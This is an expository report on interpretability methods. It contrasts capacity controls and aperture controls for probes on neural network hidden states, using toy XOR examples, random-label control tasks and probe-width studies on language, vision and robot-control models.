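# Capacity controls and aperture controls in interpretability experiments: what each rules out

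## Probes, and the two explanations the controls test

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it computes. One of its most common tools is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property of an input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, from the numbers a larger network computes internally. The larger network's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, that is some evidence that those numbers contain information about the property.

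How strongly a probe's score supports a claim about the network depends on what else could have produced that score. The probe might have learned the task from its training labels, with the network supplying little more than a way to tell inputs apart. Or the probe might have received the answer through a route the experiment wasn't meant to test, such as a cue in the input text. Capacity controls test the first explanation by changing the range of functions the probe can fit, through its form, size or training, while keeping its input the same. Aperture controls test the second by changing which part of the available information the probe receives (which layers, token positions, dimensions or text), while keeping its capacity as equal as possible.

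Researchers in the field already use the term "capacity". *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), a test of image models, has an appendix section headed "Controlling for Probe Capacity". *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a "probe capacity sweep", and *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on networks that control robots, reports a "capacity sweep". This report uses "aperture control", which is not a standard term, for a practice that papers describe in other words, such as masking an input, conditioning on a baseline or probing a single position. The term is unrelated to the "aperture" parameter of conceptors, which are matrices that filter activations.

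### Hidden states and the probes that read them

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which replaces every token's vector with a new one, so a token has a different vector after layer 10 than after layer 9. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation, and a probe takes it as input. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the layers below a hidden state as an encoder that produces it and the layers above as a decoder that turns it into an output.

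*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how far a model's written reasoning drives its answers, describes probes on a network with 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per hidden state. A prompt of 100 tokens would produce 4,200 hidden states, or about 15 million numbers. The probes used three token positions from one layer at a time, which makes 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 numbers. These were compressed to 128 by principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. At layer 22, the 128 components retained 52.7% of the variance. The choices of token positions, layer and number of components are all choices of aperture.

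The simplest probe is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its form as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b).$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function $g$ that turns it into a prediction, for instance a probability. For a yes-or-no property this amounts to drawing one flat boundary through the space of hidden states. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a layer of simple nonlinear units in between:

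$$\hat{y} = g(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The boundary can now bend. The MLP is also much bigger. On the 128 compressed features, a linear probe for a three-way label has 387 adjustable numbers, and the MLP in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, with 256 hidden units, has 33,795.

### The best attainable score

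Write $F$ for the set of functions that a probe can fit, and $r(h)$ for the part of the hidden state that it may use, with a fixed value such as zero in place of the rest. The best attainable score for a label $y$ is

$$S(F, r) = \max_{f \in F}\ \text{score}\big(f(r(h)),\, y\big),$$

with the score taken over the whole population of inputs and not over a sample. (Strictly it is a least upper bound, since a maximum need not exist.) $S$ is what perfect training on unlimited data would reach. A capacity control changes $F$ and keeps $r$; an aperture control changes $r$ and keeps $F$.

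Making the probe richer by enlarging $F$ cannot lower this ideal measure, because all the old functions remain available. Widening the aperture by loosening $r$ cannot lower it either, as long as the probe can ignore whatever it newly receives. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition optional ignorance. Linear probes and ordinary MLPs meet it, because training can set the weights on an unwanted input to zero. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof to probes with several inputs and notes that an MLP whose first layer is random and frozen does not meet the condition. That layer mixes the inputs before they reach the trainable part, so the probe cannot drop one and keep the other.

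Measured scores, however, come from probes trained on a finite sample, and training may not pick the best function in $F$. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from $N$ examples by two terms. One grows with the richness of $F$ (its Rademacher complexity, roughly how well the functions in $F$ can fit random noise), and the other shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A rich probe trained on few examples can overfit badly enough to score below a less rich one.

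In practice, an MLP probe sometimes scores lower than a linear one. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, an MLP with layers of 256 and 128 units did worse than a linear probe on vectors that record only which words a sentence contains. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a linear probe scored .560 and .572 at two layers of a transformer, while an MLP scored .525 and .517. $S$ cannot have fallen in either case, because any number $z$ equals $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$, so a pair of ReLU units can reproduce whatever a linear probe computes. The lower scores must therefore come from the fitting.

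A wider aperture can lower a probe's score in the same way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared vectors from BERT, an earlier language model, with a control that kept only the identity of the word. BERT's vector for a word in a sentence determines which word it is, so in theory it cannot be less informative than the control. Yet the estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, found that with very little training data, BERT's long vectors made less information available than a simple categorical distribution did, because the probes overfitted. When a score drops under a larger probe or a wider aperture, the cause is therefore probably the probe's training rather than the hidden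 state. Overfitting also prevents an aperture control from completely isolating the effect of the aperture. Replacing half the input with zeros leaves the probe's nominal size unchanged, but the weights on those zeros have no effect, so the restricted probe has fewer usable weights with which to overfit.

### Two examples with exact answers

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each set to 0 or 1 by an independent fair coin flip. The label is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match.

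A linear probe cannot rank the positive cases above the negative ones better than chance. The label has no correlation with $a$ or with $b$, so the usual training procedure, given unlimited data, ends with both weights at zero and a prediction of one half for every input, which gives 50% accuracy. Other weights do not improve the ranking. If $a$ has weight $u$ and $b$ has weight $v$, the two positive cases score $u$ and $v$, and the two negative ones score 0 and $u+v$. Whenever $u$ is greater than 0, $v$ is less than $u+v$, and the same holds with $u$ and $v$ swapped, so each correctly ranked pair is offset by an incorrectly ranked one. The AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one) is therefore 0.5 for any weights. Raw accuracy can mislead here, because the linear rule "answer 1 unless both are 0" gets three of the four cases right, and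 a reader who saw only the 75% might think that the rule had found something.

A small MLP solves the task outright. With two ReLU units it can compute

$$\max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1),$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the two numbers is 1 and 0 otherwise. So the MLP scores 100%. Now hide $b$. Whatever $a$ is, the label is still a fair coin flip, and no function of $a$, however complicated, does better than 50%. More capacity cannot make up for the missing bit.

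In the other example, $a$ and $b$ are both copies of the label. A linear probe scores 100%, and it still scores 100% when either one is hidden. The score falls to 50% only when both are hidden.

A piece of information is sufficient if a probe can predict the label from it alone, and necessary if the probe's score falls when only that piece is hidden. In the XOR case, $a$ and $b$ are each necessary and neither is sufficient. A researcher who tested $b$ alone would find no signal and might discard it, even though the label depends on it. With the copies, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so the information is redundant. A researcher who only ever hid $b$ would see no change and might conclude that $b$ is unrelated to the label, even though the two are identical. The result of hiding one part therefore does not predict the result of keeping only that part.

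### Crossing the two controls

Combining the controls gives a 2-by-2 design in which a small probe and a large probe are each tested with a full and a restricted aperture. One more toy case shows why all four combinations are worth testing. Suppose the hidden state contains $a$, $b$ and a third number equal to $a$ XOR $b$, which is again the label, and the restriction hides that third number. The table gives $S$, measured as AUROC, for all three cases, with a linear probe as the small probe and an MLP as the large one.

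| Hidden state | Part hidden | Small, full | Large, full | Small, restricted | Large, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$; label is $a$ XOR $b$ | $b$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two copies of the label | one copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, $b$ and $a$ XOR $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When a large probe beats a small one, a linear code cannot fully explain the result. The network may encode the property nonlinearly, or the large probe may have learned the task itself. Distinguishing these explanations requires another control, such as training the same probe on random labels. When the two probes tie, the added capacity does not explain the score. Both results can come from the same hidden states. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, linear and MLP probes each reached about 80% on one task, but on a three-way classification the MLP led by about 7 points across the layers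 and peaked at 75.3%. The tie rules out added capacity as the explanation for the 80% score, but added capacity could still explain the MLP's lead on the three-way task.

In the aperture control, a drop at both probe sizes means that the hidden part supplied something these probes could not get from the rest. If neither score drops, the rest is enough for these probes, and the hidden part could equally be empty or a second copy. In the bottom row of the table, either probe alone would be misleading. A researcher using only the linear probe would conclude that hiding the third number removed the property, while one using only the MLP would think the third number didn't matter. The two scores together show that the property is still there without the third number, but no longer in a form that a linear probe can use.

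When a larger probe scores about the same as a smaller one, the result deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that serve as safety filters and stay frozen while the underlying language model changes. As a check, it replaced the linear probe with a one-hidden-layer MLP, using the same stored features from the same layer. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0079 in each of the nine settings. The paper concludes only that the failure is not specific to linear probes, and the check supports this.

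It would not support the stronger claim that the linear probe was therefore reading the network and not memorising. Small probes can memorise too. Given more input numbers than training examples, a linear probe can in general fit any labelling of those examples, including a random one, and the 10,752 raw features in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* far outnumber its 2,000 examples, which is one good reason to compress them. Held-out test data catch the crudest memorising but not all of it. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives a toy language in which the network's representation makes no distinction between two parts of speech. A probe separates them anyway, by memorising which words belong to which. The same words turn up again in the test sentences, so the held-out score looks fine. If the small probe already works like this, the large one will as well, and the two will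 tie. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* guards against a cousin of this problem by keeping all variants of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data.)

A tie also provides no evidence about leaks. If $b$ in the middle row of the table is an answer that accidentally leaked into the input, both probes find it immediately.

### What "beyond the text" can mean

A common aperture control is a text-only baseline, a readout that gets the visible text and no activations. Even if the probe on hidden states outperforms this baseline, the network cannot, in the standard sense of "information", hold information beyond the text.

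The standard sense is Shannon's mutual information $I(Y; X)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from learning $X$, for a reader who can compute anything. A network with fixed weights computes its hidden state $h(X)$ from the input $X$ and nothing else. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

$$I(Y; h(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

Processing can lose information about $Y$ but cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues applied this theorem to BERT and concluded that its vectors contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and exactly as much if no two sentences share the same vectors. The theorem also covers facts about the network itself, such as whether its next answer will be wrong, because a reader with unlimited computing power could run the network on the text. The network's vectors can contain more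 information than a baseline's input only if the baseline receives less than the network did, for example the visible answer without the prompt.

Pimentel and colleagues also argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Any probe's error yields a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe yields a tighter one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. The argument is sound if the goal is to measure mutual information. But by that measure, the hidden states can never contain more information about the task than the raw sentence, so it is hard to say why anyone would probe them. Pimentel and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. Hewitt and colleagues concluded from it that mutual information was never the goal.

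Their alternative comes from Xu and colleagues and is called usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information. It fixes in advance the family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the reader may apply. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average log loss that any function in the family can reach,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

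and the usable information is the drop from the uncertainty without $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

This is $S(F, r)$ with log loss as the score, measured against a probe that receives no input. If the family contains every function, it equals Shannon mutual information. With a limited family, the data processing inequality fails, and Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show why it should. The ciphertext and the plain text carry the same Shannon information about what an opponent plans, but a reader who cannot break the code gets almost nothing from the ciphertext, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, the hidden state in the XOR example has one full bit of Shannon information about the label, one usable bit for an MLP and none for a linear probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*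 (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can combine high total information with low usable information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a measure of learnable structure on the premise that the same data can be random to one observer and structured to another, depending on how much each can compute.

A claim that hidden states contain information beyond the text always depends on the probe and baseline used, because it means that the probe predicts some property better from the hidden states than the baseline does from the words. A probe on almost any hidden state will outperform a baseline that only counts words. If the baseline is itself a capable language model, the gap may close even though the network under study hasn't changed.

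Hewitt and colleagues used this idea to separate what a layer contributes from what the words alone supply. They trained one probe on a baseline vector $B$ joined to the hidden state and another on $B$ joined to zeros, then took the difference in performance. This is an aperture control, though they don't call it that. The usual method instead subtracts the performance of a probe on the word vectors from that of a probe on the hidden state. On ELMo, an older language model, the usual method estimated 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. When both probes had the word vectors, the estimates were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word vectors already supplied. The measure also gives the right answers on the toy examples. In the XOR case, $b$ provides no information by itself but adds one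 bit for an MLP that already has $a$. In the copy case, $b$ provides one bit by itself but adds nothing once the probe has $a$.

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier, when they began training decoders on brain activity. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) call it "decoding from the retina" in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. The brain works out what an object is from signals in the eye, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina, but it doesn't follow that the retina recognises them. Stanford NLP makes the same point with a camera. A neural network can label the camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean that the camera classifies images.

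Limiting the decoder helps, but not completely. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that even simple linear decoders often pick up signals that the brain region does not use. In their most telling example, decoders recover the direction of motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. If decodability tracked representation, direction would be easier to decode from MT+.

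The right size for a probe depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ivanova and colleagues see no reason to limit the probe if the question is only whether the property can be predicted from the hidden state. If the question is whether later layers could easily use the property, the probe should resemble those layers. A linear probe resembles them only roughly, because most of the steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear. Harding similarly treats probes as proxies for whatever the rest of the network does with the vector, and adds that a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it.

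### Hiding a token from the probe, and hiding it from the network

An aperture control on token positions gives the probe only the hidden states at later positions, to test whether its score depends on an earlier word. Those states can still carry information about the earlier word, because the network computed them with that word in its input.

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention step that moves information between positions. At each position, the network computes weights over the tokens available to that position, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their hidden states, and adds the result to the current position's hidden state. After a few layers, each hidden state mixes information from multiple tokens. Pimentel and colleagues give the example "love is blind". "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and only the rest of the sentence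 settles which, so a probe that tags it correctly from its hidden state alone is relying on context that attention has put there.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in models that write text from left to right, the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. In principle, all the information in those tokens survives. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for such models, with standard random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. One step of the proof needs only a single example of weights that give the two prompts different states. When the prompts differ early on, the example is an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first token where they differ and writes that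 token into the last position. Billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same state.

Restricting a probe to the last position hides nothing from an unlimited reader, who can recover the whole prompt from that position alone, but it hides a good deal of usable information from real readers. How much it hides depends on the probe and on what attention copied to that position. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering the exact text uses the hidden states at every position, and they leave an efficient method for the last state alone to future work.

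A version of the XOR example shows the difference between hiding a position and hiding a token. Suppose the prompt is two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, and attention copies $a$ into the second position. If a researcher hides the first position from the MLP, it still scores 100%, because the second position now holds both bits. This result correctly shows that the MLP doesn't need the first position, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a test of whether the MLP needs $a$.

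To hide the token, the researcher has to remove or replace it in the input and run the network again, or block the attention paths that lead from it. In the toy example, the second position then contains $b$ alone, and every probe drops to 50%. A real model, however, now processes a different and perhaps odd text, so every hidden state downstream of the change may differ in ways unrelated to the missing fact. If a probe trained on the original hidden states then does worse, the cause could be the missing token or the unfamiliar input. Retraining the probe on the altered runs partly addresses the second explanation, but it doesn't correct for changes in how the network handles the text.

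## Random labels and larger probes, from part-of-speech tagging to robot control

Like the probe in Stanford NLP's toy language, a probe can score well on new sentences just by memorising each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can score this way. They gave it another task with the same input vectors and possible answers, but with random labels.

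### A random label for each word

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives one word's vector and picks one of 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each distinct word. If "run" is assigned the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in every sentence, in both training and test data, regardless of context. They drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones, so guessing common tags works about equally well on both tasks.

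Their other task was dependency edge prediction, in which the probe predicts which word a given word depends on grammatically ("red" in "the red car" depends on "car"). The answer is a position in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules for choosing that position: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. They could not assign each word a random position because sentences differ in length.

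Because a word keeps its random label, a probe that has memorised the label also gets it right on held-out text. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. No pattern links one word's label to another's, so the probe has to learn every word separately. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

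The table gives the percentages for probes trained on 39,832 sentences, using the first contextual layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scores each pair by combining the two words' vectors through a single weight matrix.

| Probe, default settings | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
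| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The text of the paper credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a run with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs.)

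In part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with an MLP adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones. The MLP could have reached nearly all of its 97.3% by memorising words, so the extra 0.1 is no evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe can also memorise, since it reaches 71.2% on the random labels.

On dependency edge prediction, the larger MLP beats the bilinear probe by 4.9 points on the real task and by 9.6 on the control, so memorising could account for the whole lead. Hewitt and Liang nonetheless conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, because an MLP stayed ahead (92.8 to 91.0) after they had tuned every probe for selectivity. But that MLP also led on the control, 89.8 to 83.1, so memorising could still explain its lead on the real task.

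The tuning showed that the usual probes were far larger than tagging required. Cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control score from 92.8 to 80.6 but its tagging score only from 97.3 to 97.2. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity on tagging from 4.2 to 3.4.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten MLP probes with those of ten linear ones. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined separate signs that the word was a proper noun and that it looked plural. If they are right, the probes created a distinction that was not present in the network.

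### The network's share of the control score

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a result that does not fit Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The claim is plausible because training on English would not lead a network to encode a random table of tags, so any accuracy on the task would have to come from the probe.

They append the word in question to the sentence and have GPT-2, an early language model, predict a label as its next token, instead of training a separate classifier. Training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the input, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed. They compare this prompt probe with an MLP and a linear probe, both on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values.

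| Probe | GPT-2: tagging | Control | Selectivity | Reset GPT-2: tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The prompt probe is the worst of the three when judged by selectivity on the trained model. But on the reset model it barely beats a rule that always answers with the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it can learn very little by itself. Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by giving up the control task's assumption that only the probe does the learning. If that were true, the probe should do about as well on any network, but its control score dropped from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the reset one. They concluded that the score depends on the representation as well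 as on the probe.

The prompt probe is the weakest evidence for this because it works through GPT-2's own layers, so resetting the weights destroys the probe along with the representations it is meant to read. The MLP and linear probes are stronger evidence. They sit outside the network and stay intact after the reset, but their control scores still fell by 24 and 13 points.

The network very probably contributes the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe on the control task must work out which word each vector came from and then produce that word's tag. The probe memorises the tags, but the network determines how easy the words are to recognise. This effect appears in their comparison of layers, where the same kind of linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on an untrained network placed on top of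 ELMo's trained word vectors. They interpret these differences as a sign that word identity gets harder to extract in the later layer. That interpretation is sensible, but it uses the control score to measure the layer, while elsewhere the paper uses it to measure the probe.

A toy case shows how much the two can differ. The vocabulary has 500 nouns and 500 verbs, a coin flip decides each word's label, and the probe is always linear.

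| The hidden state contains | Noun or verb | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coordinate for every word | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One number, for noun or verb | 100 | about 52 | about 48 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 |

(The figure is 52 rather than 50 because the better guess for 500 coin flips is right slightly more than half the time.) Selectivity varies by 48 points even though the kind of probe stays the same. The top and bottom rows have the same selectivity, although only the bottom network has a number that stands for "noun". High selectivity therefore means that memorising words cannot account for the whole score, while low selectivity means only that it might. The survey by Barez and colleagues similarly takes a low value to mean that nobody can tell what the probe exploited.

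Selectivity can be negative in real networks too. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for twelve properties at 19 stages in the training of two Pythia language models. For two of the properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, selectivity was negative at every stage. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the hidden state, whereas link length and depth depend more on the surrounding sentence. The random labels were therefore easier to predict. But selectivity on both properties rose steadily as the models trained, so a negative value didn't mean that the models were learning nothing about syntax.

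Their five tasks on word statistics, such as how common a word or word pair is, went wrong in the opposite direction. No word or word combination from the training data appeared in the test data, so memorised labels were useless. The control score, measured in $R^2$ (the share of variance explained, where guessing the average scores zero), fell below zero, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score. The split between training and test data had already ruled out memorising, so subtracting the control gave no further information.

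### Shuffling examples instead of words

Many later experiments assign a random label to each example rather than to each word. Hewitt and Liang distinguished the two methods. The difference matters because when every example has its own random label, nothing a probe memorises in training helps it on held-out examples, so a probe of any size should score at chance on them.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies such a shuffle to probes that predict whether a language model has answered a medical question correctly. AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 across layers with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the probe reads a correctness signal rather than spurious structure, but the shuffle cannot show this because it breaks the labels' link both to correctness and to anything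 correlated with correctness, such as question length. A probe that relied entirely on length would also fall to chance. The test can detect faults in the procedure, such as test examples slipping into the training set. It also shows why choosing the best layer after the fact can mislead, since in one of the 16 settings the best layer reached 0.622 on shuffled labels.

The same confusion appears in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text. It assigns a random answer letter to each four-option question and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. If each question appears only once in the data, control accuracy on held-out questions should be near 25% for a probe of any size, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

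Random labels are informative only if they are assigned according to whatever the probe might memorise. Hewitt and Liang assigned them by word, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned them by position in the reasoning text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, requires a random-label task and a separate control for surface cues. This second control is the strongest classifier that can be built from the visible differences between the two sets of questions.

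### The dispute over probe size

The case for small probes is that their success is easier to credit to the network. If a probe can do little more than weigh and add, the network must have put the property into a form that weighing and adding can reach. Li and colleagues describe a common belief that a simple probe cannot learn the task itself. The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags shows that this belief is false, but it is still true that the more a probe can compute, the less we can learn about the network from its success.

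Pimentel and colleagues argued for always using the best probe, even if it is large, because a weak probe underestimates how much information a representation contains. A linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point, so researchers often follow a failed decoding with a larger probe.

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, offers evidence for both sides. Researchers first found that nonlinear probes could recover whether each square was black, white or empty, while linear probes did poorly. Later work showed that linear probes succeed if the labels are "belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "belongs to the opponent". A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Recovering its colour from ownership is thus the XOR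 problem from the toy examples, with ownership and turn as the two bits. The network did represent the board, as the nonlinear probes' success suggested, and the linear probes' failure was misleading. But the nonlinear probes computed colour from ownership and turn themselves, so it would have been wrong to infer from their success that the network stores the board as colours.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested decoders in a case where the right answer is known exactly. They used patches of 3 × 3 black or white pixels. Only 512 such patches exist, so they could compute how much information about a patch survives a small network layer with added noise. They then checked whether ranking two layers by how well a decoder reconstructs the patch gives the same order as ranking them by the exact information. When one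 layer had learned a task and the other had random weights, a comparison that tends to matter in probing studies, the linear decoder agreed with the exact ranking in 67.8% of pairs, an MLP decoder in 76.6% and the best possible decoder in 90.1%. Even the best decoder was wrong in a tenth of the pairs, because reconstruction error and information are different quantities.

I would not expect the dispute to end with a winner, since each side is worried about a different mistake.

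 Reporting the score at several probe sizes guards against both, and two studies from 2026 do so.

### A ladder of wider decoders

Spiridonov and colleagues applied their method to nine image-recognition networks. The convolutional layers in these networks turn each small patch of their input into a list of numbers, $z$, of varying length. The decoder tries to reconstruct the patch from $z$ and is scored by $R^2$ on held-out images.

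Their main decoder is linear, and they compute its weights with an exact formula (least squares), so a poor training run cannot distort the result. The wider decoders add an MLP to it:

$$\hat{X} = W_{\text{lin}}\,z + b_{\text{lin}} + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2.$$

The MLP has 1, 4 or 16 times as many hidden units as $z$ has dimensions. Training starts from the exact linear solution, with $W_2$ and $b_2$ at zero, so every wide decoder is initially identical to the linear one. This largely avoids a problem in other studies, where an MLP scored below a linear probe because it was poorly trained.

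They ran this ladder on four layers in each of five networks, testing each layer with its trained weights, with random weights, and with weights optimised for reconstruction, for 60 cases in all. They decided beforehand that going from 4 to 16 times the width should change $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, but the change was that small in only 63%.

All the failures were in layers that compress their input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this compression by dividing the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches by the number of outputs. Every curve was flat in the 21 cases where this ratio was below 1, compared with only 44% of curves in the other 39 cases.

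A flat curve rules out insufficient width as the reason the smaller decoder scored low, at least up to the largest width tested. Like any tie between probes, it does not show that the score reflects the network rather than the probe. The 21 flat cases are flat because layers that don't compress their input let even a linear decoder recover almost everything, which leaves wider decoders almost no room to improve.

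A rising curve rules out the claim that the smaller decoder had recovered everything recoverable, so Spiridonov and colleagues call their scores for squeezing layers lower bounds. As with any larger probe, the gain need not come from a nonlinear code, since the wide decoder may have learned what image patches usually look like and used that to fill in missing details.

The shuffled-target control was meant to measure how much a decoder can fit when its input and target are unrelated. To pass, $R^2$ had to be below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, but it was in only 58%. The average was 0.107 at 4 times the width and 0.124 at 16 times. After a complete shuffle, $R^2$ should be about zero, because no decoder should do better on held-out data than predicting the average patch. If the variance in the formula pools all the entries of a patch, predicting each entry's own average would earn a positive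 score, but that score would be the same at every width. The rise with width remains unexplained, which makes the control hard to interpret.

The comparison with random weights is more useful. It changes the network but keeps the decoder and the patches the same, so it is neither a capacity control nor an aperture control. A decoder can learn the same things about typical patches in both conditions, so a difference between the conditions must come from the weights. In 18 of 20 layers, that difference had the same sign with the linear decoder as with the widest one. The median change in its size was 0.010, and the largest was 0.061.

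Spiridonov and colleagues therefore disregard differences smaller than about 0.01. By that rule, the average effect of training is too small to interpret in four of the nine networks, including ResNet50 (−0.003), but it is clear in AlexNet (−0.103). A negative value means that the decoder recovers less of the input from trained layers than from random ones. A high reconstruction score therefore does not show that training made a layer preserve its input.

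### Probe width and a robot's progress

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* varies the width of a probe on $\pi_{0.5}$, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The probes predict the fraction of the task remaining, which falls evenly from 1 at the start of a recorded demonstration to 0 at the end. Their input is the activations from the first layer of the network's language-model component, averaged over all tokens. They have 0 (a linear probe), 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 hidden units. The linear probe has 2,049 parameters, and the widest has about 2.1 million.

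The researchers trained each probe once on the true labels and once on labels shuffled across all the recorded moments. They report a large performance gap between the two, even for wide probes, and conclude that the layer contains real information about progress.

How much the gap proves depends on whether it is measured on training or held-out demonstrations. On the training demonstrations, a probe with enough capacity could memorise the shuffled labels and close the gap, so a gap that persists at 1,024 units would rule out that the probe can fit any set of labels. On held-out demonstrations, the shuffled labels are unpredictable at every width, so the best a probe can do is answer 0.5 each time, with an average error of 0.25. The gap then mostly reflects how well the probe does on the true labels.

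A widening gap also needs care, because it can have two causes. If the error on true labels falls, the larger probe extracts information that the smaller one did not. But the error on shuffled labels can also grow. A probe that has memorised noise gives arbitrary answers on new data, and two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. The gap could therefore grow by about 0.08 without any improvement on the real task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* limits this effect by keeping each probe's best result on the held-out data.

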